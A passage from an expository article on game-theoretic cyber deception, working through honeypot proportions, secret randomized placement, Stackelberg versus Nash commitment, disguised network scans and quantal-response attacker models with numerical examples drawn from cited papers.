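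With no honeypots the loss would be 30. The thresholds come from the attacker's break-even points. An attacker who attacks an active system gains 30 if it is real and loses 110 if it is fake, so 50 active real systems need 50 × 30/110 = 13.6 active honeypots for the attack to stop being worthwhile. With a quiet system the attacker gains 10 or loses 20, so 50 quiet real systems need 25 quiet honeypots. A network with 100 real systems therefore needs about 39 honeypots. Each honeypot beyond that adds its running cost of 5 and deters nobody, so the best proportion is just past the threshold.

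When more than 79% of the real systems are active, the paper recommends that the defender instead stop at the lower threshold, where every honeypot looks active and the attacker still attacks everything. The paper's payoffs do not support this. When 85% of real systems are active, the defender loses 33.5 per real system by stopping there, as the paper reports, but only 28.7 by going just past the upper threshold. The 79% figure appears to come from an algebra error in the formula for the lower threshold's payoff. With the correct formula, passing the upper threshold is best in this example however many real systems are active.

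A defender who aims just past a threshold relies heavily on accurate numbers. If an attack costs the attacker 5 instead of the assumed 10, then 100 real systems, half of them active, need 67 honeypots instead of 39. If the defender built only 39, the attacker would still attack every quiet system, and the defender would lose 26.1 per real system instead of 17.9. Building too many does much less harm, since 28 unnecessary honeypots would add only 1.4 to the loss per real system. A defender who is unsure of the attacker's costs should therefore build more than the formula recommends.

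The paper also shows by simulation that the two sides can learn to play this way without calculating anything, if each responds to how often the other has made each choice. The average loss took about 20,000 rounds to settle, and the simulated attacker knew the proportion of honeypots throughout. A real intruder would have to estimate that proportion from far fewer attacks.

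## Random placement, secrecy and commitment

A random strategy keeps its guarantee against an attacker who knows the probabilities, but only while the result of the draw stays secret. In the game with systems worth 5, 4 and 3, a defender whose placement is known loses at least 4, because the attacker takes the best real system. Secret random placement lowers the average loss to 2.553. If the attacker learns the result of the draw, the average loss rises to 4.51, which is worse than always faking the 5, because the draw often puts the fake on the 4 or the 3 and the attacker then takes the 5.

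Learning about a single system can do nearly as much damage. Under the optimal mix, an attacker who knows whether one particular system is real still earns 2.553 on average from taking it when it is real, and also takes the best of the others when it is fake.

| What the attacker knows besides the probabilities | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.55 |
| Whether the 3 is real | 3.30 |
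| Whether the 4 is real | 4.36 |
| Whether the 5 is real | 4.51 |
| The whole draw | 4.51 |

The defender should still randomize when there is a small risk of a leak. If an insider reveals the whole draw with probability *t*, the expected loss is 2.553 + 1.957*t*. The same mix remains the defender's best choice until *t* passes 63%, and faking the 5 every time is best only when *t* is above 80%.

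With several honeypots or guards, the harm from a partial leak also depends on how the defender combines them. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two guards and four targets. If the attacker hits target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if that target is guarded and loses 2 if it is not. For targets 3 and 4, the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. The attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard today.

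| How the defender pairs the guards | Expected loss without the leak | Expected loss with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Targets 1 and 2 two times in three, otherwise 3 and 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| All six possible pairs, with carefully chosen probabilities | 0 | 0.89 |
| Target 1 always; the second guard on 2 (5/9), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The first two plans guard each target equally often, so they are equivalent without a leak. Under the first, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are open. The third plan is the best against this leak, since an attacker learns nothing by watching a target that always has a guard.

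One probability per target is therefore no longer enough to describe a plan, and the shortcut that made air marshal schedules easy to compute fails. Xu and colleagues show that a key step in finding the best plan becomes NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. That step is manageable if information can leak about only a few targets.

### Why moving first costs nothing

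In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg used such games to study competing firms. An attacker who has learned the defender's probabilities is playing a Stackelberg game, whereas an attacker who knows nothing of the defender's plans is in effect choosing at the same time as the defender. If the game is zero-sum and both sides play optimally, the attacker does equally well in either case.

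If the defender commits first, the best commitment is the minimax strategy, which gives an expected loss of *V*. If the attacker announced probabilities first, the attacker could still guarantee *V*, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. Simultaneous play can't be better for the defender than having the attacker commit first, or worse than committing first, so it also yields *V*. All three orders of play give 2.553 in the 5, 4, 3 game. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) and *Lecture Note 16* (Kroer, 2022) both derive the equivalence from von Neumann's theorem.

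The argument holds only if the leader commits to probabilities. Kroer's counterexample for a fixed choice is rock-paper-scissors, where a player who must commit to one throw always loses. Conitzer also distinguishes committing to probabilities from drawing a choice at random and committing to that. In the second case the other player sees the result, so the leader does no better than with the best fixed choice. Mixing disguises likewise gained nothing against an attacker who knew the real systems.

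Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, make the same point about sensors placed along an intruder's possible routes. They compare an attacker who sees nothing, one who sees the placement probabilities and one who sees the sensors themselves. Randomizing improves on the best fixed layout only if the attacker responds to the probabilities and not to the sensors' actual positions.

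The Honeypot Selection Game has the same property, because it is zero-sum and the defender's strategy is a rule that assigns disguises to each possible network. An attacker may know the whole rule. In the one-system game, the best rule is to copy the real system, so the disguise is not random and the only secret is which of the identical systems is real.

### When the payoffs are not opposite

Outside zero-sum games, committing first can be a real advantage. Kroer gives the example of an inspector who wants to deter cheating:

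| | Cheat | Don't cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −6, −9 | −1, 0 |
| Don't inspect | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

The inspector's payoff comes first in each cell. If both sides choose at the same time, the inspector inspects one time in ten, the other side cheats one time in five, and the inspector averages −2. An inspector who can publicly commit to inspecting one time in ten, or very slightly more, removes the incentive to cheat and averages about −0.1. The inspection rate is practically the same, but now the other side can see it and is deterred. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004), in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, prove that a player who commits to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the equilibria of the simultaneous game. (If the follower is indifferent between responses, the exact statement depends on how ties break.)

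This creates a dilemma for a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker has been watching, since the best strategy to announce may be a poor one to play unseen. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues resolve it for a large class of games in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. In these games the attacker hits one target, and each target has four payoffs, as in the air marshal example. The only restriction on the payoffs is that a guard at the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. If a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set, then every Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender can play it whether or not the attacker is watching.

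The proof first shows that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff, as in a zero-sum game. Rescaling the attacker's probabilities target by target turns the game into a zero-sum one without changing the defender's preferences between strategies. Suppose that a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than that minimum. The defender could instead start from a minimax strategy and withdraw a little cover from the targets the attacker had favoured, just enough to make them the attacker's best choices. These targets would still have more cover than under the Stackelberg strategy, so the defender would do better, which is a contradiction. The condition allows the defender to withdraw cover from one target at a time.

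A defender who can fake any system separately satisfies the condition. Air marshals don't, because they fly out and back and can't guard only one of the two flights. Korzhyk and colleagues construct a case in which this matters. One guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. If target 1 is attacked, the defender gains 10 with a guard there and 9 without, and the attacker gains 2 or 5 respectively. If target 2 is attacked, the defender loses 2 with a guard there and 3 without, and the attacker gains 3 or 4 respectively. Targets 3 and 4 are worth at most 1 to the attacker.

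If the attacker is watching, the defender should guard the first pair just under half the time. Target 1 then stays more attractive to the attacker than target 2, and the defender gets about 9.5. If the attacker isn't watching, the only equilibrium has the defender always guarding the first pair. The attacker then hits target 2, and the defender gets −2.

Such cases are rare when the attacker attacks one target. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with 10 targets for each of many settings. When the condition failed, the Stackelberg strategy was outside every equilibrium in fewer than 6% of the games. With two or three simultaneous attacks, this happened far more often, even when the condition held.

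One of their examples has three targets. The defender loses 11 from an attack on the first target if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. At each of the other two, the defender loses 3 without a guard and nothing with one. A visible guard at the first target is worthwhile because it sends both attacks elsewhere. An invisible guard there reduces the loss by only 1, so in the simultaneous game the defender leaves the first target unguarded and it is always attacked.

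Intruders who break into one machine often try others, so this exception matters for honeypots. It does not arise in a zero-sum model, because the minimax theorem holds however many systems the attacker can hit. Lin and colleagues show that the Nash and Stackelberg payoffs also coincide if the defender's loss is always the same multiple of the attacker's gain.

### A network is usually set up once

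A police force can draw a new patrol schedule every morning, but a company may leave its network unchanged for months. It may therefore be unclear what "fake the 5 with probability 0.489" means to a defender who will do it only once. In *Deceiving Cyber Adversaries*, Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues (2018) argue that because administrators seldom modify their networks, the attacker's view is static and the defender can commit only to one fixed scheme.

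The minimax guarantee holds even if the placement is drawn only once, because it is an average over the possible results, taken before the draw. An attacker who knows the randomization rule but not the result faces the same odds months after the network goes live as one who arrives the day after.

A single draw bunches a defender's losses together. Suppose ten intruders who never communicate all attack the 5, and each can steal its full value. The defender loses 25.5 on average, with a 49% chance of losing nothing and a 51% chance of losing 50. A security firm that draws separately for a hundred clients loses an amount per client much closer to the average.

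The more serious problem is that intruders may return or tell others what they found. In the 5, 4, 3 game, an intruder can attack the 5 on the first visit. If it was real, the intruder attacks it again on every later visit, and if it was fake, the intruder switches to the 4. On average, the intruder earns 2.553 on the first visit and 4.51 on each later visit.

| Visits by the same intruder | One random draw, kept | Always fake the 5 | New secret draw before each visit |
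|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.55 | 4 | 2.55 |
| 2 | 7.06 | 8 | 5.11 |
| 3 | 11.57 | 12 | 7.66 |
| 4 | 16.09 | 16 | 10.21 |
| 10 | 43.15 | 40 | 25.53 |

By the fourth visit, the single draw has lost the defender more than openly faking the 5 every time would have. The same happens if four intruders share what they learn.

Drawing again restores the guarantee in this game because the defender can fake any of the three systems. It may help the intruder when the real systems are fixed and only the honeypots change, as in the game of Píbil and colleagues. Suppose the real system is worth 2 and the honeypot appears to be worth 1 on one visit and 2 on the next. An intruder who compares the two scans can see which machine changed and attack the other. *A Differentially Private Game Theoretic Approach for Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (2020) notes a similar danger when real systems are disguised, because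 an attacker who could accurately observe the earlier disguises could deduce what every system really is.

So a defender with fixed real systems should probably keep the original honeypots until there is reason to think someone has identified one. An attack on a honeypot is such a reason, and the defender will see it. An intruder also learns something by stealing from a real system, but the defender may never notice the theft.

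### One fixed disguise for each real system

Schlenker and colleagues' Cyber Deception Game is a zero-sum Stackelberg game in which the defender falsifies real systems' replies to network scans instead of adding honeypots. Each system has a true value to the attacker, which may be zero or negative if the attacker would waste effort or steal false data. Each system can take on only certain appearances, and each disguise uses up part of a budget. The attacker can't distinguish systems that look alike, so they pick an appearance and attack a random system that has it.

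In one example, three systems are worth 10, 6 and 0, and there are two possible appearances. The system worth 10 can have only the first appearance, the system worth 6 only the second, and the worthless system either one. If the worthless system looks like the one worth 10, an attacker who can't tell them apart earns 5 on average by attacking one of them, so the attacker chooses the system worth 6. If it looks like the one worth 6, attacking one of those two earns 3 on average, so the attacker chooses the system worth 10. The defender therefore loses 6 with the first disguise and 10 with the second.

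No scheme could bring the defender's expected loss below 5.33, the average value of the three systems. Any disguise sorts the systems into groups whose members look alike, and at least one group must have an average at or above the overall average. The defender reaches this bound only if every group has the same average, as when all the systems look the same.

Choosing between the two schemes by coin toss wouldn't help here, because the attacker could tell which one was in use by counting the systems with each appearance. It does help in some other networks. Suppose the systems are worth 6, 6, 4 and 0, each 6 is tied to a different appearance, and the 4 and the 0 can take either. The best fixed scheme pairs the 4 with one 6 and the 0 with the other, and an attacker who knows the scheme gains 5 on average. If a secret coin toss decides which 6 is paired with the 4, each pair is worth 4 on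 average, which is the lowest loss possible. The defender tosses the coin once and never has to change the network.

Restricting the defender to a fixed scheme is thus a pessimistic assumption about secrecy. It suits a defender who expects an insider to reveal the disguises, but a static network alone doesn't justify it. Other researchers let the defender randomize. *Learning Generative Deception Strategies in Combinatorial Masking Games* (2021) describes a zero-sum game in which the defender hides some features of each machine with probabilities that depend on the real network. This works better than hiding features completely at random or by a rule that ignores what the machines really are.

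Schlenker and colleagues prove that finding the best fixed scheme is NP-hard, using a puzzle that asks whether a list of whole numbers adding up to 2*r* can be split into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes the value of a system that can take either of two appearances, and two more systems worth −*r* are each tied to a different appearance. The defender can keep the attacker's gain at zero exactly when the split exists, so a fast way to find the best scheme would also solve the puzzle. A simple approximate method takes the systems in random order, gives each the appearance that keeps the attacker's best gain lowest at that point, repeats this with 1,000 orders and keeps the best result. With 15 systems this took under a second and gave the attacker between 1.8% and 3.4% more than the exact solution.

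All of this assumes what Schlenker and colleagues call a powerful attacker, who knows the exact scheme. Their naive attacker has a fixed preference between appearances, perhaps based on public vulnerability data, and ignores the possibility of deception. If the defender knows the preference, the defender can put the least valuable systems behind the favourite appearance. For the systems worth 10, 0 and 6, the losses are:

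| Scheme | Powerful attacker | Naive attacker who prefers the first appearance | Naive attacker who prefers the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 0 looks like the 10 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| The 0 looks like the 6 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

In their simulations with random values, each kind of scheme did much better against the attacker it was designed for. With only five systems, however, the choice of scheme made little difference against the powerful attacker. They acknowledge that real attackers' knowledge falls between these two extremes, and that many attack more than one system.

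If a defender is confident of a naive attacker's preference, whether to rely on it depends on how likely the attacker is to know the scheme. Suppose a naive attacker would choose the second appearance, and the attacker knows the scheme with probability *k*. Making the 0 look like the 6 then gives the defender an average loss of 3 + 7*k*. The safer disguise gives a loss of 6 whether or not the attacker knows the scheme, so the riskier one is better only if *k* is below 43%.

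## When the two sides' payoffs are not exact opposites

On real networks, the attacker's gains almost always differ from the defender's losses. A zero-sum solution still guarantees that no attacker can push the defender's expected loss above the value of the game. This guarantee depends only on the defender's losses, so it holds whatever the attacker wants, as long as those losses are right. The solution also predicts how a rational attacker will behave, but that prediction holds only if the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

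Take the game in which the defender secretly fakes one of three systems worth 5, 4 and 3, and suppose the attacker values the same systems at 3, 4 and 5. An intruder might, for example, want one employee's desktop more than the customer database. The defender can calculate the probabilities from either set of values:

| Value to the defender | Value to the attacker | Chance of being real, using the defender's values | Expected loss if attacked | Chance of being real, using the attacker's values | Expected loss if attacked |
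|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.511 | 2.553 | 0.851 | 4.26 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.638 | 2.553 | 0.638 | 2.55 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.851 | 2.553 | 0.511 | 1.53 |

A defender who solves the zero-sum game using their own values loses 2.553 on average whatever the attacker does. The attacker will choose the system that the defender values at 3 and gain 4.26, but the extra gain does not increase the defender's loss. However, the zero-sum solution wrongly predicts that the attacker will spread attacks over all three systems and hit the fake 30.4% of the time. This attacker always chooses the same system and hits the fake only 14.9% of the time, which matters to a defender who hoped to study intruders.

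A defender who uses the attacker's values makes all three systems equally attractive to the attacker. The defender's expected loss then ranges from 1.53 to 4.26, depending on which system the attacker picks. If the defender slightly less often fakes the system that the attacker values at 5, the attacker will prefer that system and the defender will lose only about 1.53. But this works only if the defender is right about the attacker's values.

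The Honeypot Selection Game has the same property. Its linear program measures every attack by what the defender loses, so its solution limits the defender's loss whatever the attacker's goals are, provided the prior is right.

### Charging the attacker for an attack

Even a small difference between the two sides' payoffs separates the guarantee from the prediction. Suppose both sides value the systems at 5, 4 and 3, but attacking the 5 takes extra effort that costs the attacker 1, whether or not the system is real. The three attacks are equally attractive if

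$$5(1-f_5)-1\;=\;4(1-f_4)\;=\;3(1-f_3)$$

The systems are then real with probabilities 0.660, 0.574 and 0.766. This is the defender's Nash strategy, and it makes the system worth 5 a fake less often than before because the cost already discourages attacks on it.

The attacker's extra cost does not help the defender, whose expected loss in equilibrium is still 2.553. The attacker's equilibrium probabilities must make the defender indifferent about which system to fake, and that depends only on the defender's losses. So the attacker still attacks the three systems with probabilities 0.255, 0.319 and 0.426, and the defender's expected loss is 2.553 under every plan. The defender's Nash strategy adds risk without reducing this loss, since an attacker who always attacks the system worth 5 causes an expected loss of 3.298.

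The cost can help a defender who commits first and lets the attacker see the probabilities. If the defender fakes the system worth 5 very slightly more often than in the Nash strategy, the attacker prefers one of the other two systems, and the defender loses about 2.298.

| Defender's plan | Expected loss if the attacker avoids the 5 | Expected loss if the attacker takes the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax, ignoring the attack cost | 2.553 | 2.553 |
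| Commit, trusting that the attack costs 1 | 2.298 | 3.298 |

Trusting the cost estimate saves the defender 0.255 if it is right and loses an extra 0.745 if it is wrong, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack on the 5 is below 25.5%. A small error is enough to cause the larger loss. If the attack really costs 0.9 instead of 1, the attacker expects 2.398 from the 5 and 2.298 from each of the others, and so attacks the 5.

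The defender can compromise by planning for a smaller cost, *c*. The expected loss is then 2.553 − 0.255*c* if the true cost is at least *c*, and at most 2.553 + 0.745*c* if it is lower. One way to choose *c* is minimax regret, which Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues apply to rangers protecting wildlife from poachers in *Making the most of Our Regrets*. A plan's regret is how much worse it does than the plan the defender would have chosen knowing the true payoffs. Minimax regret means choosing the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. If the defender knows only that the cost is between 0 and 1, this gives a *c* of about 0.2. The expected loss is then 2.50 if the attacker avoids the 5 and 2.70 if not, and the regret is at most 0.20. The largest regret is 0.26 for the minimax strategy and 1 for planning for a cost of 1.

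Sometimes the defender creates the mismatch deliberately. In *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (Gould and Vamvoudakis, 2025), the true game is zero-sum, but the attacker sees and responds to altered payoffs. The defender chooses the alteration, up to a size limit, and the best action to go with it. In the 5, 4, 3 game, suppose the defender convinces the attacker that the 5 is worth only 4. The defender's best plan against this belief has an expected loss of about 2.4 instead of 2.553. But if the attacker isn't fooled and takes the 5, the expected loss is 3.

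### The case for playing safe

Equilibrium play and the minimax strategy both give the defender 2.553 on average, but only the minimax strategy guarantees it. Game theorists have argued about this situation since the 1960s. Because they usually count gains instead of losses, they call the safe strategy *maximin*: it maximizes the smallest gain a player can expect. Ismail (2014), in *Maximin equilibrium*, gives a simple example, with the row player's payoff first in each cell:

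| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Bottom | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the row player picks Top three-quarters of the time and the column player picks each column half the time. Their average payoffs are 3 and 4, respectively. But the row player can guarantee an average of 3 by picking each row half the time. The Nash strategy averages 4 if the column player picks Left and 2 if the column player picks Right, so the row player takes a risk even though its expected payoff in equilibrium is no higher.

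This game is strategically equivalent to one that Aumann and Maschler discussed in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972). According to Ismail, they did not know what to recommend, but the maximin strategies seemed preferable to them. John Harsanyi had already argued in 1966 that players should use maximin in such games. Aumann was firmer in 1985, when he wrote that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies". The 1972 paper did not endorse playing safe in general, since its abstract says it also gives examples that cast doubt on the minimax solution even in zero-sum games, when players move in stages.

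*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) gives two practical reasons for using maximin. A player who uses it needs to know only their own payoffs, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium requires the opponent's payoffs too. Linear programming also finds a maximin strategy quickly, while no known method finds a Nash equilibrium quickly in every two-player game. The paper further proves that in some games both players do strictly better when both use maximin than in any Nash equilibrium, and that this remains true when the payoffs change slightly.

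The main objection to maximin is that it guards against moves an opponent would never make. Ismail shows this by giving both players a third option, called "trick". A player who uses it gets 0, and an opponent who doesn't loses a tiny amount. The maximin strategy is now to play "trick" and get 0, because every other choice risks the tiny loss. But no sensible opponent would inflict that loss, since they would give up an average payoff of 3 or 4 to do it.

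In the honeypot game, the equivalent is a system that matters greatly to its owner but is useless to intruders. Suppose no intruder has any use for the system worth 5. The minimax strategy still fakes it 49% of the time and loses 2.553. A defender sure of this would fake only the other two and lose 1.71, but would lose the full 5 if an intruder destroyed the system out of spite. The two strategies have the same expected loss when the chance of such an attack is 25.5%, as before. So a defender with good evidence of what attackers don't want loses much more than necessary by using the minimax strategy.

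### Why the payoffs differ

The payoffs may not be exact opposites because a capture can gain the defender more than the intruder loses, as with the capture prize discussed earlier. Each side also has costs that are not gains for the other. In the main example from *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, an attack on an active honeypot gains the defender only 15 after costs, while the attacker loses 110.

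Costs like these make a game much harder to solve, so it is tempting to drop some of them. Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, in *Approximate Solutions for Attack Graph Games with Imperfect Information*, study intruders who attack in several steps, and propose four ways of turning their game into a zero-sum one. In one outcome in their example, the attacker steals something worth 40 after spending 12 on attacks, and the defender has spent 1 on a honeypot. The true payoffs are 28 for the attacker and −41 for the defender. The four versions treat this outcome differently:

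| What the zero-sum version counts | Defender's loss in the example | What remains correct |
|---|---|---|
| The stolen value only | 40 | The limit on theft, but not on total cost |
| The stolen value minus the attacker's costs | 28 | The attacker's best response to a given plan |
| The stolen value plus the honeypot's cost | 41 | The limit on the defender's total loss |
| All three | 29 | The attacker's best response to a given plan |

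The last column follows from the difference between the guarantee and the prediction. A version that uses the defender's true losses keeps the guarantee. A version that includes the attacker's costs predicts the attacker's responses correctly, because the attacker can't change what the defender has already paid for the honeypot. But it counts the attacker's spending as a gain for the defender, so its loss figure is too low. The third version is the better choice for a defender who wants a dependable limit.

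A third reason is that attackers have different goals. Korzhyk and colleagues cite work pointing out that terrorists care about the cost of an attack and its propaganda value, which may not matter much to the defender. Network intruders also want different things. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes ransomware groups that attack the storage behind virtual machines, because encrypting it disables every machine at once. Espionage groups target devices at the edge and core of the network, where they can stay for a long time. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, classed 41% of the groups it observed in 2025 as financially motivated, down from 55% in 2024. A company can seldom know which kind of intruder it will face, but the guarantee holds even if it doesn't know.

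Some models give the two sides separate values for the same system. In the game of Sayed and colleagues with eight known flaws, version 2 of the CVSS severity score gives these values for the three most serious:

| Flaw | Value to the defender | Value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell, in a widely used logging library | 10.0 | 9.19 |
| Microsoft Exchange, a mail server | 9.16 | 7.79 |
| Ripple20, in networking software for small devices | 8.69 | 10.0 |

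The defender most wants to protect Log4Shell, and the attacker most wants to exploit Ripple20. This difference comes from the payoff formulas, not from evidence about attackers. The defender's formula uses the flaw's impact score, while the attacker's uses its overall score and how easy it is to exploit.

### When the attacker is indifferent

Plans that rely on the attacker's payoffs usually leave the attacker indifferent between several targets, because protecting one target more than necessary wastes protection that another could use. The defender's loss then depends on which of these targets the attacker chooses. The standard solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender. The usual justification is that the defender can adjust the plan slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers that target, as in the example with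 the attack cost.

Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, show that the adjustment is sometimes impossible. In one of their examples, a single guard can protect either the first three of four targets together or the fourth alone:

| Target | Attacker's payoff if unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded | Defender's payoff if guarded |
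|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −8 | −3 | 30 |

If the guard protects the first three targets half the time, attacking any of them gains the attacker 0 on average, and attacking the fourth loses 2. The standard solution assumes that the attacker picks target 2, which is worth 50 to the defender. But no adjustment makes the attacker strictly prefer target 2. Target 3 is best for the attacker if the guard protects them slightly less than half the time, and target 1 is best if it's slightly more. Either way the defender gets about 0 instead of 50. The defender can reliably get at most about 8.8, by protecting the first three targets slightly more than 9 times in 14 so that the attacker chooses target 4.

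Guo and colleagues also generated random games with 400 to 800 targets and three to five guards. In 18% to 38% of the games, depending on the setting, the standard solution overstated the payoff the defender could obtain. Fixing this takes little extra computing time, because the defender can identify the targets an attacker could ever strictly prefer and plan using only those.

The problem arises only when the defender can't adjust the protection of each target separately. Guo and colleagues prove that the defender can get the payoff expected from the standard solution if any subset of a schedule is also a possible schedule and the attacker's assumed target has some protection. Korzhyk and colleagues use the same subset condition to compare Stackelberg and Nash strategies. A defender who can fake any one system satisfies the subset condition. The tiny adjustment then works, but only against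 an attacker who notices tiny differences and never makes a mistake.

### Planning for mistakes

Quantal response is a model of an attacker who does make mistakes. If attacking target *j* has an expected payoff *U*ⱼ, the attacker chooses it with probability

$$P(j)\;=\;\frac{e^{\lambda U_j}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}$$

The number *λ* measures how accurately the attacker chooses. At *λ* = 0 the attacker is equally likely to choose any target, and as *λ* grows the attacker gets closer to always choosing the best one. With *λ* = 10, a target whose payoff is 0.1 below the best is chosen 37% as often as the best, and a target 0.5 below is chosen less than 1% as often. Targets with equal payoffs are equally likely to be chosen at every value of *λ*.

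A defender can choose the probabilities that minimize the expected loss to such an attacker, which gives a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium. In the 5, 4, 3 game with a cost of 1 for attacking the 5, and *λ* = 10, the plans compare as follows:

| Defender's plan | Fake the 5 | Fake the 4 | Fake the 3 | Loss the plan promises | Loss to the quantal attacker | Largest loss to any attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
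| Minimax | 0.489 | 0.362 | 0.149 | 2.553 | 2.553 | 2.553 |
| Standard Stackelberg | 0.340 | 0.426 | 0.234 | 2.298 | 2.631 | 3.298 |
| Quantal | 0.381 | 0.410 | 0.209 | 2.390 | 2.390 | 3.094 |

The standard plan makes the three systems equally attractive to the attacker, so a quantal attacker chooses the system worth 5 a third of the time. The defender then loses more than with the minimax strategy, which ignores the attacker's payoffs. The quantal plan fakes the system worth 5 more often, and the attacker chooses it only about 3% of the time. With this plan, the defender loses 0.163 less than with the minimax strategy, but would lose 3.094 to an attacker who always chose that system.

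Rahman and colleagues tested this approach in *Beyond Best Response*. Their larger game extends the eight-flaw game of Sayed and colleagues to a network of 16 machines with several copies of most systems, including three servers with the Log4Shell flaw and two gateways with Ripple20. The defender places one decoy at random. The defender gains five times the attacker's value for the machine by catching the attacker and loses ten times its own value for the machine by missing, with adjustments for costs. The reported payoffs are the defender's, so −76.92 is a loss of 76.92.

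| Severity scores used | Payoff the standard plan promises | Payoff it gets against a quantal attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS version 3 | −76.92 | about −77.4 |
| CVSS version 2 | −63.1 | about −80 |

Both shortfalls arise because the attacker is indifferent between several machines. With version 3, the standard plan leaves the attacker indifferent between the three Log4Shell servers and the two Ripple20 gateways. The plan assumes that the attacker picks the machine that hurts the defender least, while the quantal attacker picks each a fifth of the time. The five outcomes differ by only 1.3 points, so the defender loses half a point more than the plan predicts. With version 2, the attacker is indifferent between nine machines, and the defender's payoff ranges from −63.1 to −91.7 depending on which one is attacked. Rahman and colleagues prove that, as *λ* grows, the shortfall approaches the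 difference between the best of the tied payoffs and their average.

A tiny adjustment is not enough to steer a quantal attacker. The defender must make one target better for the attacker than the others by an amount comparable to 1/*λ*, which requires a noticeable change in protection elsewhere.

The quantal plan takes the ties into account from the start. Rahman and colleagues computed it for six assumed values of *λ* and tested each plan against attackers with six true values, on networks of 8 and 16 machines and with both versions of the scores. The quantal plan did better than the standard one in all 144 comparisons, even when the assumed *λ* was 100 times too high or too low. In the 16-machine game with version 3, the two plans were nearly identical and the gains were small, from 0.03 to 0.49 points out of about 77. The gain was much larger with version 2, where the quantal plan designed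 for *λ* = 2 scored −65.5 against an attacker with that *λ*, compared with about −80 for the standard plan.

The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% come from a separate test with 25 settings of the rewards and costs. They are percentages of the standard plan's payoff, in games whose payoffs Rahman and colleagues rebuilt and rescaled for each setting. Such percentages depend on where zero is on the payoff scale. In the version 3 game, one plan improved the defender's average payoff from −77.44 to −77.25, or about 0.25%. Adding 77 to all the defender's payoffs would change no one's best choice, but the same improvement would then be from −0.44 to −0.25, or 43%. So the percentages show that the quantal plan beat the standard plan in every setting, but not how much a defender would gain.

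Rahman and colleagues also tested a plan designed for *λ* = 2 against 18 attackers who chose targets in different ways, again in the 16-machine game with version 3. It beat the standard plan against 12 of them, including attackers whose mistakes followed a different distribution and attackers who accepted any target close enough to the best. The gain was largest, up to 1.08 points, against an attacker who resolved near-ties in the way that hurt the defender most. The two plans did about equally well against two attackers, and the *λ* = 2 plan did worse by 0.12 to 0.24 points against the other four. Three of those four usually chose the single best target and otherwise chose completely at random, and the fourth assumed that the defender placed the decoy uniformly at random. All four concentrated their attacks on the target predicted by the standard plan's assumption about ties, which favored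 that plan.

When the payoffs are not exact opposites, an attacker who makes mistakes can hurt the defender more than one who always responds optimally, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. In the eight-machine game with version 3, the best plan against an attacker with *λ* = 0.5 got −51.19, compared with −48.94 for a perfect attacker and −47.34 for one with *λ* = 0.1. The most damaging attackers were moderately confused ones, who sometimes chose targets that mattered more to the defender than to themselves.

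The choice of *λ* remains a weak point. Rahman and colleagues suggest 5 as a default and take their typical range of 0.5 to 2 from experiments in which people attacked physical targets. But the effect of *λ* depends on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying *λ* by ten, so a value fitted in one game may not suit another. Outside the laboratory, Nguyen and colleagues found that quantal response predicted where poachers struck in a Ugandan park far better than perfect rationality did, although adding the distance to each location improved the predictions further. The model also treats identical machines as separate options, so three copies of a server attract three times as many attacks as one. An intruder who first chose a kind of server and then a copy would behave differently, and Rahman and colleagues leave that case for future work.

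Their comparisons also leave out the minimax strategy for the defender's own payoffs. For the eight-machine game with version 3, the numbers that Sayed and colleagues published are enough to calculate it:

| Defender's plan | Systems where the decoy may go | Payoff if the attacker behaves as predicted | Payoff if the attacker takes the Exchange server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Stackelberg | Log4Shell, Ripple20, Heartbleed | −48.9 | −63.2 |
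| Minimax | The same three and Exchange | at least −55.0 | −55.0 |

The standard plan never protects the Exchange server, because its value to the attacker in the model is only 3.92. If its true value to the attacker were above about 4.1, it would be the attacker's best target, and the defender would lose 14 points more than the plan's guarantee. Under version 2 of the same scoring system, its value is 7.79.

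## Attackers who move through a network in several steps

In the games so far, the attacker hits one system and the game ends. Real intruders usually break into whatever system they can reach and use it to get to a more valuable one, so a system can matter mostly because of what it gives access to.

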